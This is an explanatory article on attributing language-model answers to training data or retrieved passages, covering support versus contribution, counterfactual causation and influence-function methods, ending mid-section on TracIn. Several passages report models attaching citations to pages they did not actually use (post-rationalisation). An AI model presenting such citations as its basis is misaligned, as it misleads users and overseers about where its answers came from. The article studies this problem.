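# Can attribution methods show which sources shaped a language model's answer?

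## What does it mean for a source to shape an answer?

In research on language models, attribution means tracing what a model writes back to the text it came from, which may be a document in the model's training data or a passage supplied with the question. Two research fields took up the problem separately, and *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that they used the word for different things. Researchers in natural language processing meant finding a document that supports the model's statement, while those in machine learning meant finding the training examples that led the model to make it. Chatbots now put numbered citations after their sentences, and readers can easily assume that a cited source both supports the statement and led the model to make it.

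### Two routes to an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the tokens before it. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training sets the weights. Developers feed in documents, measure how little probability the model gave to each token that really came next, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. The size of the error is the loss. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as an average over all n training examples:

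L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁; θ) + ℓ(z₂; θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ; θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on example z.

Every training document adjusts the same weights, θ. An encyclopedia article on the Suez Canal, a school quiz and a travel blog may all make "1869" a little more probable after "The Suez Canal opened in", but the trained weights don't record how much each document contributed. What a model can produce from its weights alone is called its parametric memory.

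A language model's weights don't change when it answers a question. The model receives the question and any accompanying text, called the context, and generates its response one token at a time. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) write the probability of the i-th token as p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁), where C is the context, Q is the question and r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ are the response tokens so far. A sentence in the context can therefore affect every token of the response. Its effect disappears if we remove it and ask again, unlike the effect of anything the model learned in training.

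Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context before it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave the method its name, combined a trained model's parametric memory with a searchable "non-parametric" memory that developers could replace as the world changed.

A retrieval-augmented language model can copy an answer from a passage or recall it from training. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes a simple test for copying, which involves putting a false answer, "Milan", into the context and checking whether the model repeats it. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) accordingly separate the search for an answer's sources in the training data from the search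 in external documents.

### One answer, several histories

Suppose a user asks a RAG system when the Suez Canal opened. The search step finds five pages. The system answers "The Suez Canal opened in 1869 [2]", and page 2 contains the sentence "The canal opened in November 1869." The year is right, the page exists, and the page backs up the answer. Any of the following could have happened:

- The model took the year from page 2. Without that page it would have given a wrong year, or none.
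- The model recalled the year from training and then attached a page that agreed with it. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.
- The model would have written 1869 from memory alone, and would also have written it from page 2 alone.
- The year came from page 4, a timeline of Egyptian history, and the citation went to page 2 because page 2 is the one about the canal.
- The model's memory wavered between 1869 and 1867, and page 2 tipped the balance.

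A citation can look the same to the user whether or not the model used the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that statement. The model may have used the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then looked for a match. They conjecture that nobody can judge such a citation without also examining the process that produced it. Citations also don't reliably stay with the passage that supports the answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) pasted four words of a model's answer about Heath Ledger into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model moved its citation there.

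Testing what a model already knows also doesn't show whether a page shaped its answer, because a model can hold a fact in its weights and still take its answer from the page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, typically a date, in the retrieved pages with a false one and asked the question again. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, could give the true value without any pages for 220 claims, but it reported the false value from the edited pages for 191 of them. However, the edit creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory, so the result is only indirect evidence about the ordinary case, in which they agree.

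### Support and contribution

Worledge and colleagues offer terms for distinguishing these histories. A source supports an answer if it states or implies what the answer claims. They call this corroborative attribution and list stricter and looser tests for it: the answer's words appear exactly in the source, the answer fairly paraphrases something in it, or the answer follows logically from it. Under any of these tests, support depends only on the two texts, so page 2 would support "1869" just as well if a different model, or a person, had written that answer.

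In contributive attribution, a source contributes to an answer if it had a causal effect on it. That effect is specific to one model on one occasion, and comparing the source's text with the answer cannot establish it. Worledge and colleagues define contribution for training documents by comparing the model with a counterfactual one that never saw the document. The comparison can use the change in loss, meaning how much less probable the original answer becomes, or the change in the answer's content. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document from the training data changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed by the content measure. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", it did not, because the claim is the same, though a measure based on loss could register a difference.

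Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the distinction to passages in the context, where a passage can support an answer without contributing to it, or contribute without supporting it. When the model recalled 1869 and then cited page 2, the page supported the answer but did not contribute to it. Now suppose page 2 contains only the sentence "Work on the canal began in 1859", and the model misreads it and answers that the canal opened in 1859. The page caused the error, but nothing in the context supports the answer. Someone trying to correct the system needs to find the misread sentence, which a search for contributing passages would find and a search for supporting ones would miss.

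Training data can also contribute to an answer without supporting it. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for scoring training documents sometimes rank documents on unrelated subjects highly. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a document can affect how a model phrases dates without containing the date in the answer.

### Faithful and merely plausible

Research on explanations offers an older, related distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a model's output plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached the output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

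Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human raters cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to which words the model relied on.

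Evaluating citations by asking people whether the cited page supports the sentence has the same problem. The Suez citation passes this test in all five histories. Some systems write the answer first and then search for a supporting page, and Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design. The page may fully support the answer, but it could not have shaped it unless it was also in the training data, which the citation does not record.

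Usage varies on whether a faithful citation must also support the statement. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Under that definition, a citation to the misread page about 1859 is unfaithful, even though that page produced the answer. It seems clearer to define faithfulness by causal effect alone and to ask about support separately. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A yes-or-no judgment can be too coarse for a citation as well, as with the model that wavered between 1869 and 1867.

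### What hangs on the difference

A reader who wants to check a claim mostly needs a source that supports it. Someone who opens page 2, finds a good encyclopedia and reads 1869 there has learned when the canal opened, whatever happened inside the model. Abbas and colleagues object that a page which agrees with a claim it did not produce lacks "confirmatory power", which is too strong as a general claim. The objection does apply when the model chooses the citation because it agrees. If three of the five pages gave 1869 and two gave 1870, a model answering from memory could cite one of the three, and a reader who followed only that citation would not learn that the pages disagree.

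Contribution matters more when someone is counting how many sources support a claim. A user who gets 1869 from the model and then finds it on page 2 may think that two independent sources agree, but the page adds no support if the model copied the year from it. If the model instead recalled the year from training, the agreement is some evidence that the year is right, though weaker if the training data included page 2 or the article that page 2 was copied from.

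Payment and credit depend almost entirely on contribution. Thousands of authors have demanded compensation for the use of their work in training, and Worledge and colleagues observe that a payment scheme would have to find every major contributor and give the same result each time it ran. A scheme based on support would pay anyone who stated the fact, including people whose pages were not in the training data. Requests to delete personal data raise a similar problem because the developer has to show that the data no longer affects the model, whether or not other documents contain the same facts.

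A developer looking for the training data behind a model's fault needs documents that both influenced the output and concern the same subject. Deleting a document that merely repeats a falsehood may not change the model's behaviour if the model learned the falsehood elsewhere. Worledge and colleagues warn that deleting an influential document on an unrelated subject may not change the output's meaning either. They describe a similar need in a lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a model's help. The lawyer wants current local law that supports the clauses, and also wants to know whether the clauses came from another country's contracts.

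### The removal test

The claim that a source contributed to an answer is causal, and the direct way to test it is to remove the source, run the process again and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out when they remove one source at a time.

For a passage in the context this is easy. Delete page 2, keep the question and the other four pages, and ask again. Researchers often skip the fresh answer and measure how far the probability of the original one falls. Following Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the score for a source s is

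log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

where R is the original response. A large drop means that the response depended heavily on s. Each source costs one more run of the model, which is trivial for five pages but less so for single sentences. One of the worked examples in *ContextCite* has a context of 98 sentences, and leave-one-out would need 98 extra runs to explain one response.

For a training document, the same test means training the model again without it. Deng and colleagues write θ̂ for the weights from the full training set and θ̂₋z for the weights after training without example z. If f is the quantity of interest, such as the loss on the answer "1869", then the effect of removing z is f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂). Measuring this effect takes a complete additional training run for each document tested. Because training involves randomness, two runs on the same data give somewhat different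 models, so a careful experimenter would average over several runs with the document and several without. Worledge and colleagues consider retraining a large model from scratch impractical, but see more promise in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Nearly all research on training data therefore relies on estimates of what retraining would show.

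Even the easier version of the test, deleting a passage from the context, is hard to interpret when the answer doesn't change. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly describes a command in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned the command in training, deleting the passage barely affects the answer, so the passage gets the same low score as an irrelevant one. A second passage that states the same fact can also hide the first one's effect.

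Researchers have developed several methods for identifying an answer's sources. Training data attribution methods score training documents. Some use influence functions, which estimate the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in the average loss, while others follow the model through its training or retrain it on subsets of the data. Context attribution methods score the passages supplied to the model, often by deleting them one at a time or in random combinations. Other researchers examine the model's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Developers also train or prompt models to write citations as they answer, and some researchers ask the model which of the supplied passages its answer depended on.

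## What if several sources would each have produced the answer?

The removal test counts a source as having shaped an answer if removing the source changes the answer. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and philosophers call the relation it tests for counterfactual dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits the best-known version to David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that one event depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis accepted that an effect can have a cause it does not depend on, because something else would have brought the effect about anyway. This is common with language models, since the same fact may appear in several retrieved pages and in thousands of training documents.

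### Three documents

Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened and has three documents in its context. A and B each give the year as 1869, and C is about Egyptian cotton. The model did not learn the year in training, so it answers "1869" if it has A or B and fails otherwise. Let v(S) be 1 if the model gives the right year when it has the set S of documents, and 0 otherwise.

Leave-one-out compares the full set with the set that lacks one document:

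- A: v(A, B, C) − v(B, C) = 1 − 1 = 0
- B: v(A, B, C) − v(A, C) = 1 − 1 = 0
- C: v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) = 1 − 1 = 0

Under this definition of "shaped", nothing in the context shaped the answer, even though the model needed at least one of A and B to give it.

A sufficiency test gives the model one document and compares the result with an empty context:

- A: v(A) − v(nothing) = 1 − 0 = 1
- B: v(B) − v(nothing) = 1 − 0 = 1
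- C: v(C) − v(nothing) = 0 − 0 = 0

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture. Here, we add the documents one at a time and credit the one that changes the answer to "1869". A gets the credit in the orders ABC, ACB and CAB, B gets it in BAC, BCA and CBA, and C never does. Averaged over these six possible orders, A and B each get 1/2 and C gets 0.

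A source is necessary for an answer if removing it, and nothing else, changes the answer. It is sufficient if the model gives the answer with that source alone but not with an empty context. A and B are both sufficient here, and neither is necessary. Other arrangements give other scores:

| The model answers correctly if it has | Leave-one-out (A, B, C) | Shapley (A, B, C) | Sufficiency (A, B, C) |
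|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| both A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| any two of the three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The Shapley value is the same whether either document alone is enough or the model needs both. The bottom row could describe a model that reports a date only when two of the three pages agree on it, so no single page is necessary or sufficient. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, calls the status of such factors a key challenge in finding the causes of complex events. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a proposal that counts something as a cause if it belongs to a set of factors that is enough to produce the outcome, but would not be enough without it. By this definition, all three pages are causes in the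 bottom row, and only A and B are causes in the top row.

All three scores average the difference a document makes when we add it to some set of other documents, and they differ only in the sets they use. Leave-one-out uses the set of all the others, so it measures the effect of deleting this document alone. Sufficiency uses the empty set, so it shows whether the document could have produced the answer by itself. The Shapley value averages over sets of every size, which gives the document a share of the credit. Researchers who train a model to report its own sources must also choose among such definitions.

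Measuring the answer's probability, rather than whether it is right or wrong, turns the zeros into small numbers. Suppose "1869" has probability 0.98 with both A and B, 0.95 with either alone and 0.05 with neither. Removing A when B is present lowers the log-probability by log(0.98/0.95), about 0.03, while adding A when B is absent raises it by log(0.95/0.05), about 2.94. A's Shapley value is the average of these two differences, about 1.49.

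### Both at work, or one in reserve

None of these scores shows which document the model actually used. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second, seeing her pull the trigger, doesn't fire. The first assassin's shot clearly caused the death, but the death did not depend on it, because the second assassin would otherwise have fired. This is pre-emption, where one cause acts and another is ready to act in its place. In overdetermination, both act, as when two bullets hit at the same time. Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about whether each bullet was a cause, and he didn't want to test theories on such cases. Pre-emption troubled him more because the right verdict is obvious in those cases.

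Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. In production, one event helps to bring about another. The assassin's shot produced the death even though the death did not depend on it.

Suppose a model could either recall the year "1869" from memory or copy it from page 2. If it answers from memory alone, this is a case of pre-emption, because the page would otherwise have supplied the answer. It is also pre-emption if the model copies the year from the page when it could have recalled it. If the page and the memory both push the model towards "1869", the answer is overdetermined. Deleting the page would not change the answer in any of these three cases.

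Lewis first tried to handle pre-emption with chains of dependence. Once the assassin's bullet is in the air, her partner has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet and the bullet depends on her. This fails in Hall's example, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's rock is on its way throughout, so the breakage never depends on Suzy's. Without her rock, the bottle would have broken slightly later. Counting that later breakage as a different event would make the actual one depend on her rock, but Lewis rejected this because it creates too many causes. A dinner that slows down a poison, for example, would become a cause of death. Counting a small drop in log-probability as a sign of influence could also create too many causes, since a page that only affects the phrasing of an answer can produce one.

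Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, identifies Suzy's throw as a cause by holding fixed some of what actually happened. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause. But the method needs variables that record whose rock hit the bottle. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's.

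The function v(S) has this limitation because it records only which documents went in and which answer came out, so it cannot distinguish a model that copied the answer from one that recalled it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to measure something inside the network and hold it fixed while removing the page. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, also hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a chosen set of variables. A researcher studying a language model would therefore have to decide which internal quantities count as copying and which as recall.

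Lewis's last theory, from 2000, suggests changing the suspected cause slightly instead of removing it, a test that needs no access to the network. When a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", the soldiers obey the major. They would have acted differently if the major had shouted a different order, but not if the sergeant had. Abbas and colleagues' experiment with false dates follows the same logic. Critics point out that Billy's throw would also have mattered if he had thrown early enough, so the theory needs a limit on how large the changes may be. A false date that contradicts the model's memory may exceed that limit.

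### Dividing the credit

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, used the Shapley value to price training data. In their example, 1,000 patients supply medical records for a model that predicts heart disease, and the developer wants to pay each of them fairly. V(S) is now the performance of a model trained only on the set S. They require three things of a fair valuation:

- A record that never changes performance, whatever set we add it to, is worth nothing.
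- Two records that always make the same difference have the same value.
- If performance is a sum of scores, for instance over several test cases, a record's value is the sum of its values for each score.

Their formula for the value of record i among n records is

φᵢ = c · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of the same size as S)

where the sum and the count cover sets that leave out i. The constant c is open, and c = 1/n makes the values add up to the total gain. For document A in the earlier example, adding it to the empty set gains 1, and there is one set of that size. Adding it to C gains 1, and there are two one-document sets. Adding it to any set that contains B gains nothing. The value is (1/3) · (1/1 + 1/2) = 1/2, as before.

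Ghorbani and Zou reject leave-one-out, saying it violates their conditions, but it satisfies all three. It does violate a further condition in Shapley's own theory, that the shares add up to the amount being divided. In the example, the amount is 1 and the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.

The exact calculation needs a trained model for every subset of the data, which means more than a million training runs for only 20 records. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders, add records one by one, and stop once further records barely change the result. When they searched three datasets for wrong labels, checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors sooner than leave-one-out did. On two of the three models, leave-one-out was little better than checking examples at random. The method takes less computation for passages in a context, because the model doesn't need retraining and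 five pages have only 32 subsets.

But a fair division of credit may not describe what happened. If the model's memory and page 2 are treated as two participants, each able to produce "1869" alone, the second condition requires an equal split, even if the model never used the page. In practice, experimenters can't delete the memory, so they score only the pages. Page 2 then gets 0 on all three measures, even if the model copied from it.

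Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose giving each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. A voter on the winning side has responsibility 1 in a 6–5 vote and 1/6 in an 11–0 vote, where five others would have to switch sides first. Billy gets 0, as *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, because he was not a cause. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, contrasts responsibility with blame, which depends on what people know. If one of ten marksmen has a live bullet and none of them knows who, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. An equal split between memory and page 2 is like the marksmen's blame, because it reflects our ignorance of which one produced the answer.

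*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) presents the Shapley value as a payment scheme. Used this way, it also rewards copying. If A's owner publishes a duplicate, three documents are each sufficient to produce the answer, and each is worth 1/3. The owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although nobody has added any information.

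### Why single effects don't add up

If sources A and B would each have produced the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change it, but removing both eliminates it. The same happens with training data. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) explains that a model may barely change when it loses one of a cluster of similar examples but change a great deal when it loses them all.

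Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the size of this effect for linear regression, which fits a line or plane to data. If the data contain c identical copies of an example, removing all of them changes a prediction by

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times as much as removing one. Here h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly one copy pulls the fitted line towards itself. For five copies with h = 0.1 the ratio is 9, not 5, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1/5. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also describe cancellation, in which removing two examples changes the prediction less than removing one of them, because their effects oppose each other.

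Many attribution methods nonetheless score a group by adding up its members' scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that influence functions do this because they approximate the model's response to a change in its data as a straight line. For near-duplicates, the sum overestimates the effect of adding the group and underestimates the effect of removing it. Heo and colleagues add a correction for each pair of examples, which is large when the two affect the output in similar ways. In retraining tests on small models, the correction raised the rank correlation between predicted and true group effects by up to 0.67.

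They also used the scores to choose about 13,500 examples from a pool of 270,000 for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. With examples chosen by the corrected scores, the model averaged 66.9 on seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for randomly chosen examples and 57.3 for those chosen by the uncorrected scores. High-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so choosing the top scorers can work worse than choosing at random. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy also makes it harder to trace a fact to its documents.

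Adding up the scores of single sources can still be a useful guide to their joint effect. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* reports the surprising result that summed scores tracked the true effects of removing large, coherent groups, though they were usually too low. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's average influence over random training sets equals the sum of the single influences plus a remainder. Suppose either A or B alone would produce the answer, and separate coin tosses decide whether each is in the training set. Deleting A then changes the answer a quarter of the time, when A is in and B is out, and the same is true of B. Deleting both changes it three quarters of the time, so the sum is 1/2 and the remainder is 1/4. Averaging helps because it includes training sets that contain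 A without B.

Two experiments from 2026 removed groups of sentences from language models' training data and retrained the models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) covers 15 grammatical phenomena. For each one, it uses influence functions to identify sentences that are ranked as important but don't contain the phenomenon. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a matched random group, for every phenomenon and in all five models. It also lowered accuracy more than removing the sentences that do contain the phenomenon. Searching for sentences that state the grammatical rule would not find such a group.

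Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed every training sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts fell by 3.7 points on one corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia. These net figures understate the change, because filtering also turned some wrong answers right. Of the roughly 660 tested facts that the Wikipedia model had learned, 261 were lost, but about 400 survived even though nearly all the sentences that could have stated them were gone. The filter may have missed some wordings, and a model can sometimes guess an answer from related facts or from how common a name is. So when a document that states a fact is removed, documents that don't state it can still lead the model to the answer.

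### Is dependence all a user needs to know?

For some decisions, it's enough to know what the answer depends on, even if we don't know which source the model used. A company that wants to drop one page from its document store needs to know whether the answers will get worse, and leave-one-out measures that. But the company cannot reuse the scores for several deletions at once. If it dropped every page with a score of 0, it would drop both A and B and lose the answer.

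Requests to delete personal data also need the joint test. If A and B both contain someone's address, the model can still give the address when only one of them is deleted, so A's score of 0 does not show that the address is safe. Someone worried about a page becoming outdated needs to test an edit to the page, since deleting it does not show whether the model would repeat a new error in it. These are still questions about dependence, so the reply holds up fairly well if "dependence" includes joint deletions and edits.

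Testing for dependence fails when the question is what actually happened. Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Many juries would hold the fire that arrived first to be the actual cause, even if the other was certain to burn the house down minutes later. Similarly, an investigator who asks whether a model drew on a confidential file learns little from the fact that a public page would have led to the same answer. Dependence also doesn't settle whether a model and a page that both give 1869 are independent sources, because deleting the page may not change the model's answer even if the model copied from it.

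## How do influence functions trace an answer to training data?

Influence functions estimate, using only the trained model, how its answer would change if it were retrained without a given document. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find out which observations a model depended on most. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

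### The derivation

Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise L(θ), the average loss over n examples. Suppose we count one example, z, slightly more than the others by adding ε times its loss:

L(θ) + ε · ℓ(z; θ)

Let θ̂(ε) be the weights that minimise this new total, so that θ̂(0) is the original weights. Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is equivalent to deleting z. Retraining without z would find θ̂(−1/n) directly. An influence function gives an estimate of it instead, based on how fast θ̂(ε) changes at ε = 0 and assuming that this rate stays constant.

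At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes, one for each weight in the model, so

∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε · ∇ℓ(z; θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so we can differentiate it with respect to ε. At ε = 0 the result is

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives of L. It records how each slope changes as each weight moves. Solving for the rate of change gives

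dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

The last step passes this change on to the output f, for instance the loss on the answer "1869". By the chain rule, we multiply by the gradient of f. Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, so

f(θ̂₋z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂)

If f is the loss on "1869", a positive score means that deleting z would make the answer less probable.

The training gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ̂), measures how much a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on the document. Koh and Liang point out that examples with a high loss have the most influence, so outliers can dominate. A document that the model already predicts well has hardly any influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* shows that the gradient for a token with probability p contains the factor 1 − p, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the token, even if that token states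 the fact in question.

The query gradient, ∇f(θ̂), measures how sensitive the answer is to each weight. If training on a document changes only weights that don't affect the answer, the document's score is close to zero.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, accounts for how the other training examples limit one document's effect on the weights. The more steeply the average loss curves in a direction, the less the document can move the weights in that direction. Koh and Liang showed the effect of including H⁻¹ using a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

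### Fitting a mean

If we fit a model with a single weight, θ, to the numbers 2, 4 and 9, using the squared loss (θ − z)² for each number z, the best value of θ is their mean, 5. How much does this estimate depend on the 9?

- The training gradient for 9 is 2 · (5 − 9) = −8.
- The Hessian is 2, because each squared term has a second derivative of 2.
- The output is θ itself, so the query gradient is 1.

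The influence function therefore predicts a change of (1/3) · 1 · (1/2) · (−8) = −4/3. The actual change is −2, because the mean without the 9 is 3.

The prediction is too small because H includes the curvature from all three numbers. Deleting the 9 removes a third of that curvature, so the estimate moves further than predicted. In general, deleting z changes a mean by −(z − mean)/(n − 1), while the influence function predicts −(z − mean)/n. With 100 points, the two differ by only 1%.

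The formula makes a further error when we use it to predict the loss on a new value, say 6. This loss is 1 when the estimate is 5 and 9 when it is 3, so it rises by 8. The query gradient is 2 · (5 − 6) = −2, so the predicted rise is (−2) · (−4/3) = 8/3. The formula treats a curve as a straight line, which is a poor approximation over such a large step. With 100 points averaging 5, deleting a 9 moves the estimate so little that the predicted rise is within about 3% of the true one.

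### What goes wrong in neural networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, that training has reached it, and that the change in the data is small. One document among millions is a small change, though a large group of documents may not be. The other two assumptions usually don't hold for neural networks.

If the estimate in the example were a + b, with two weights instead of one, the minimum would no longer be unique, because a = 5, b = 0 would fit the data exactly as well as a = 2, b = 3. The loss would be flat along the line a + b = 5, so the Hessian would have no inverse and the formula would be undefined. A large network has many such flat directions.

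Developers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and to avoid fitting the data too closely. The slope of the loss is then not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions.

Koh and Liang fix this by damping, which means adding a small number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian. In the two-weight example, the inverse then exists, and the predicted change in a + b becomes −16/(3 · (4 + λ)), which approaches −4/3 as λ shrinks but is only about −1.07 when λ = 1. Deng and colleagues note that λ is hard to tune without knowing the true effects, and that too small a value can make the scores much less accurate. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related table that never gives downward curvature in any direction.

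These repairs change what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describe the new target, the proximal Bregman response function. It represents how the final weights would change if z counted slightly more and the loss were minimised again, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the weights. The result is a small adjustment to a finished model, whereas training without the document from the start could have produced a quite different model. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss changes that need several parts of a network to develop together, such as the circuits a language model uses to copy earlier text.

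Koh and Liang's own tests were encouraging but small. For a simple digit classifier, the predicted effects of deleting single training images closely matched the effects measured by retraining without them. For a neural network with 2,616 weights whose training had not converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. In that test, though, they continued training from the existing weights after each deletion instead of starting from scratch, which makes the changes easier to predict.

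They also tested the method on errors whose cause they knew. From data on 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed most of the children who had not returned to hospital, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The resulting classifier misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four children's influence scores were 30 to 40 times as high as the next highest scores. The problem had not been obvious from the classifier's weights.

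### Shrinking the Hessian

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang use an iterative method to compute H⁻¹∇f for each answer without writing out the Hessian, then multiply the result by every document's gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, the iteration can take thousands of steps per answer, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

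Grosse and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead, which builds an approximate matrix that is cheap to invert:

1. Keep only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the model that process each token separately. Treat the attention weights as fixed.
2. Assume that different layers don't interact, so that each layer has its own, smaller matrix.
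3. Split each layer's matrix in two. The gradient for a weight is an input to the layer multiplied by an error signal at its output. If the two are statistically independent, one matrix for the inputs and one for the outputs are enough. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion.
4. Measure how large the gradients really are along the main directions of the combined matrix, and correct its sizes to match.

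This work is needed only once per model, and the result can be reused for any number of answers. The tradeoff is that the method misses any effect a document had through the attention weights or interactions between layers.

Influence functions also need the training documents' gradients, and computing these for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried choosing 10,000 candidate passages by their shared vocabulary with the query, but this misses passages that are related in meaning but use different words. Their other solution was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, and then compare each training gradient with all of them in one pass.

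Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, simplify the model itself. They approximate its output by a straight-line function of the weights near θ̂. It then behaves like logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, with gradients as its inputs, and statisticians already had a good formula for deleting one example from a logistic regression. Because the gradients are as long as the list of weights, TRAK multiplies them by a random matrix that produces much shorter lists and roughly preserves the dot products between them. If φ(z) is the shortened gradient of the output on z, and Φ is the table of these for all training examples, the score of example zᵢ for a query q is

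φ(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right output on zᵢ. This has the same parts as the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. Park and colleagues then average over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to smooth out the randomness of training, and set small scores to zero.

Training several models is feasible for classifiers and small fine-tuned language models, but hardly for a large language model trained from scratch. The random projection used to shorten the gradients can also discard too much information. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that if the projected gradients are too short for the size of the model, a training example may get no higher an influence score for itself than for an unrelated query.

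### Following and comparing gradients

TracIn needs neither a Hessian nor a minimum. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. If the model trains on z with step size η, its weights move by −η∇ℓ(z), and the loss on a query q falls by approximately

η · ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(z)

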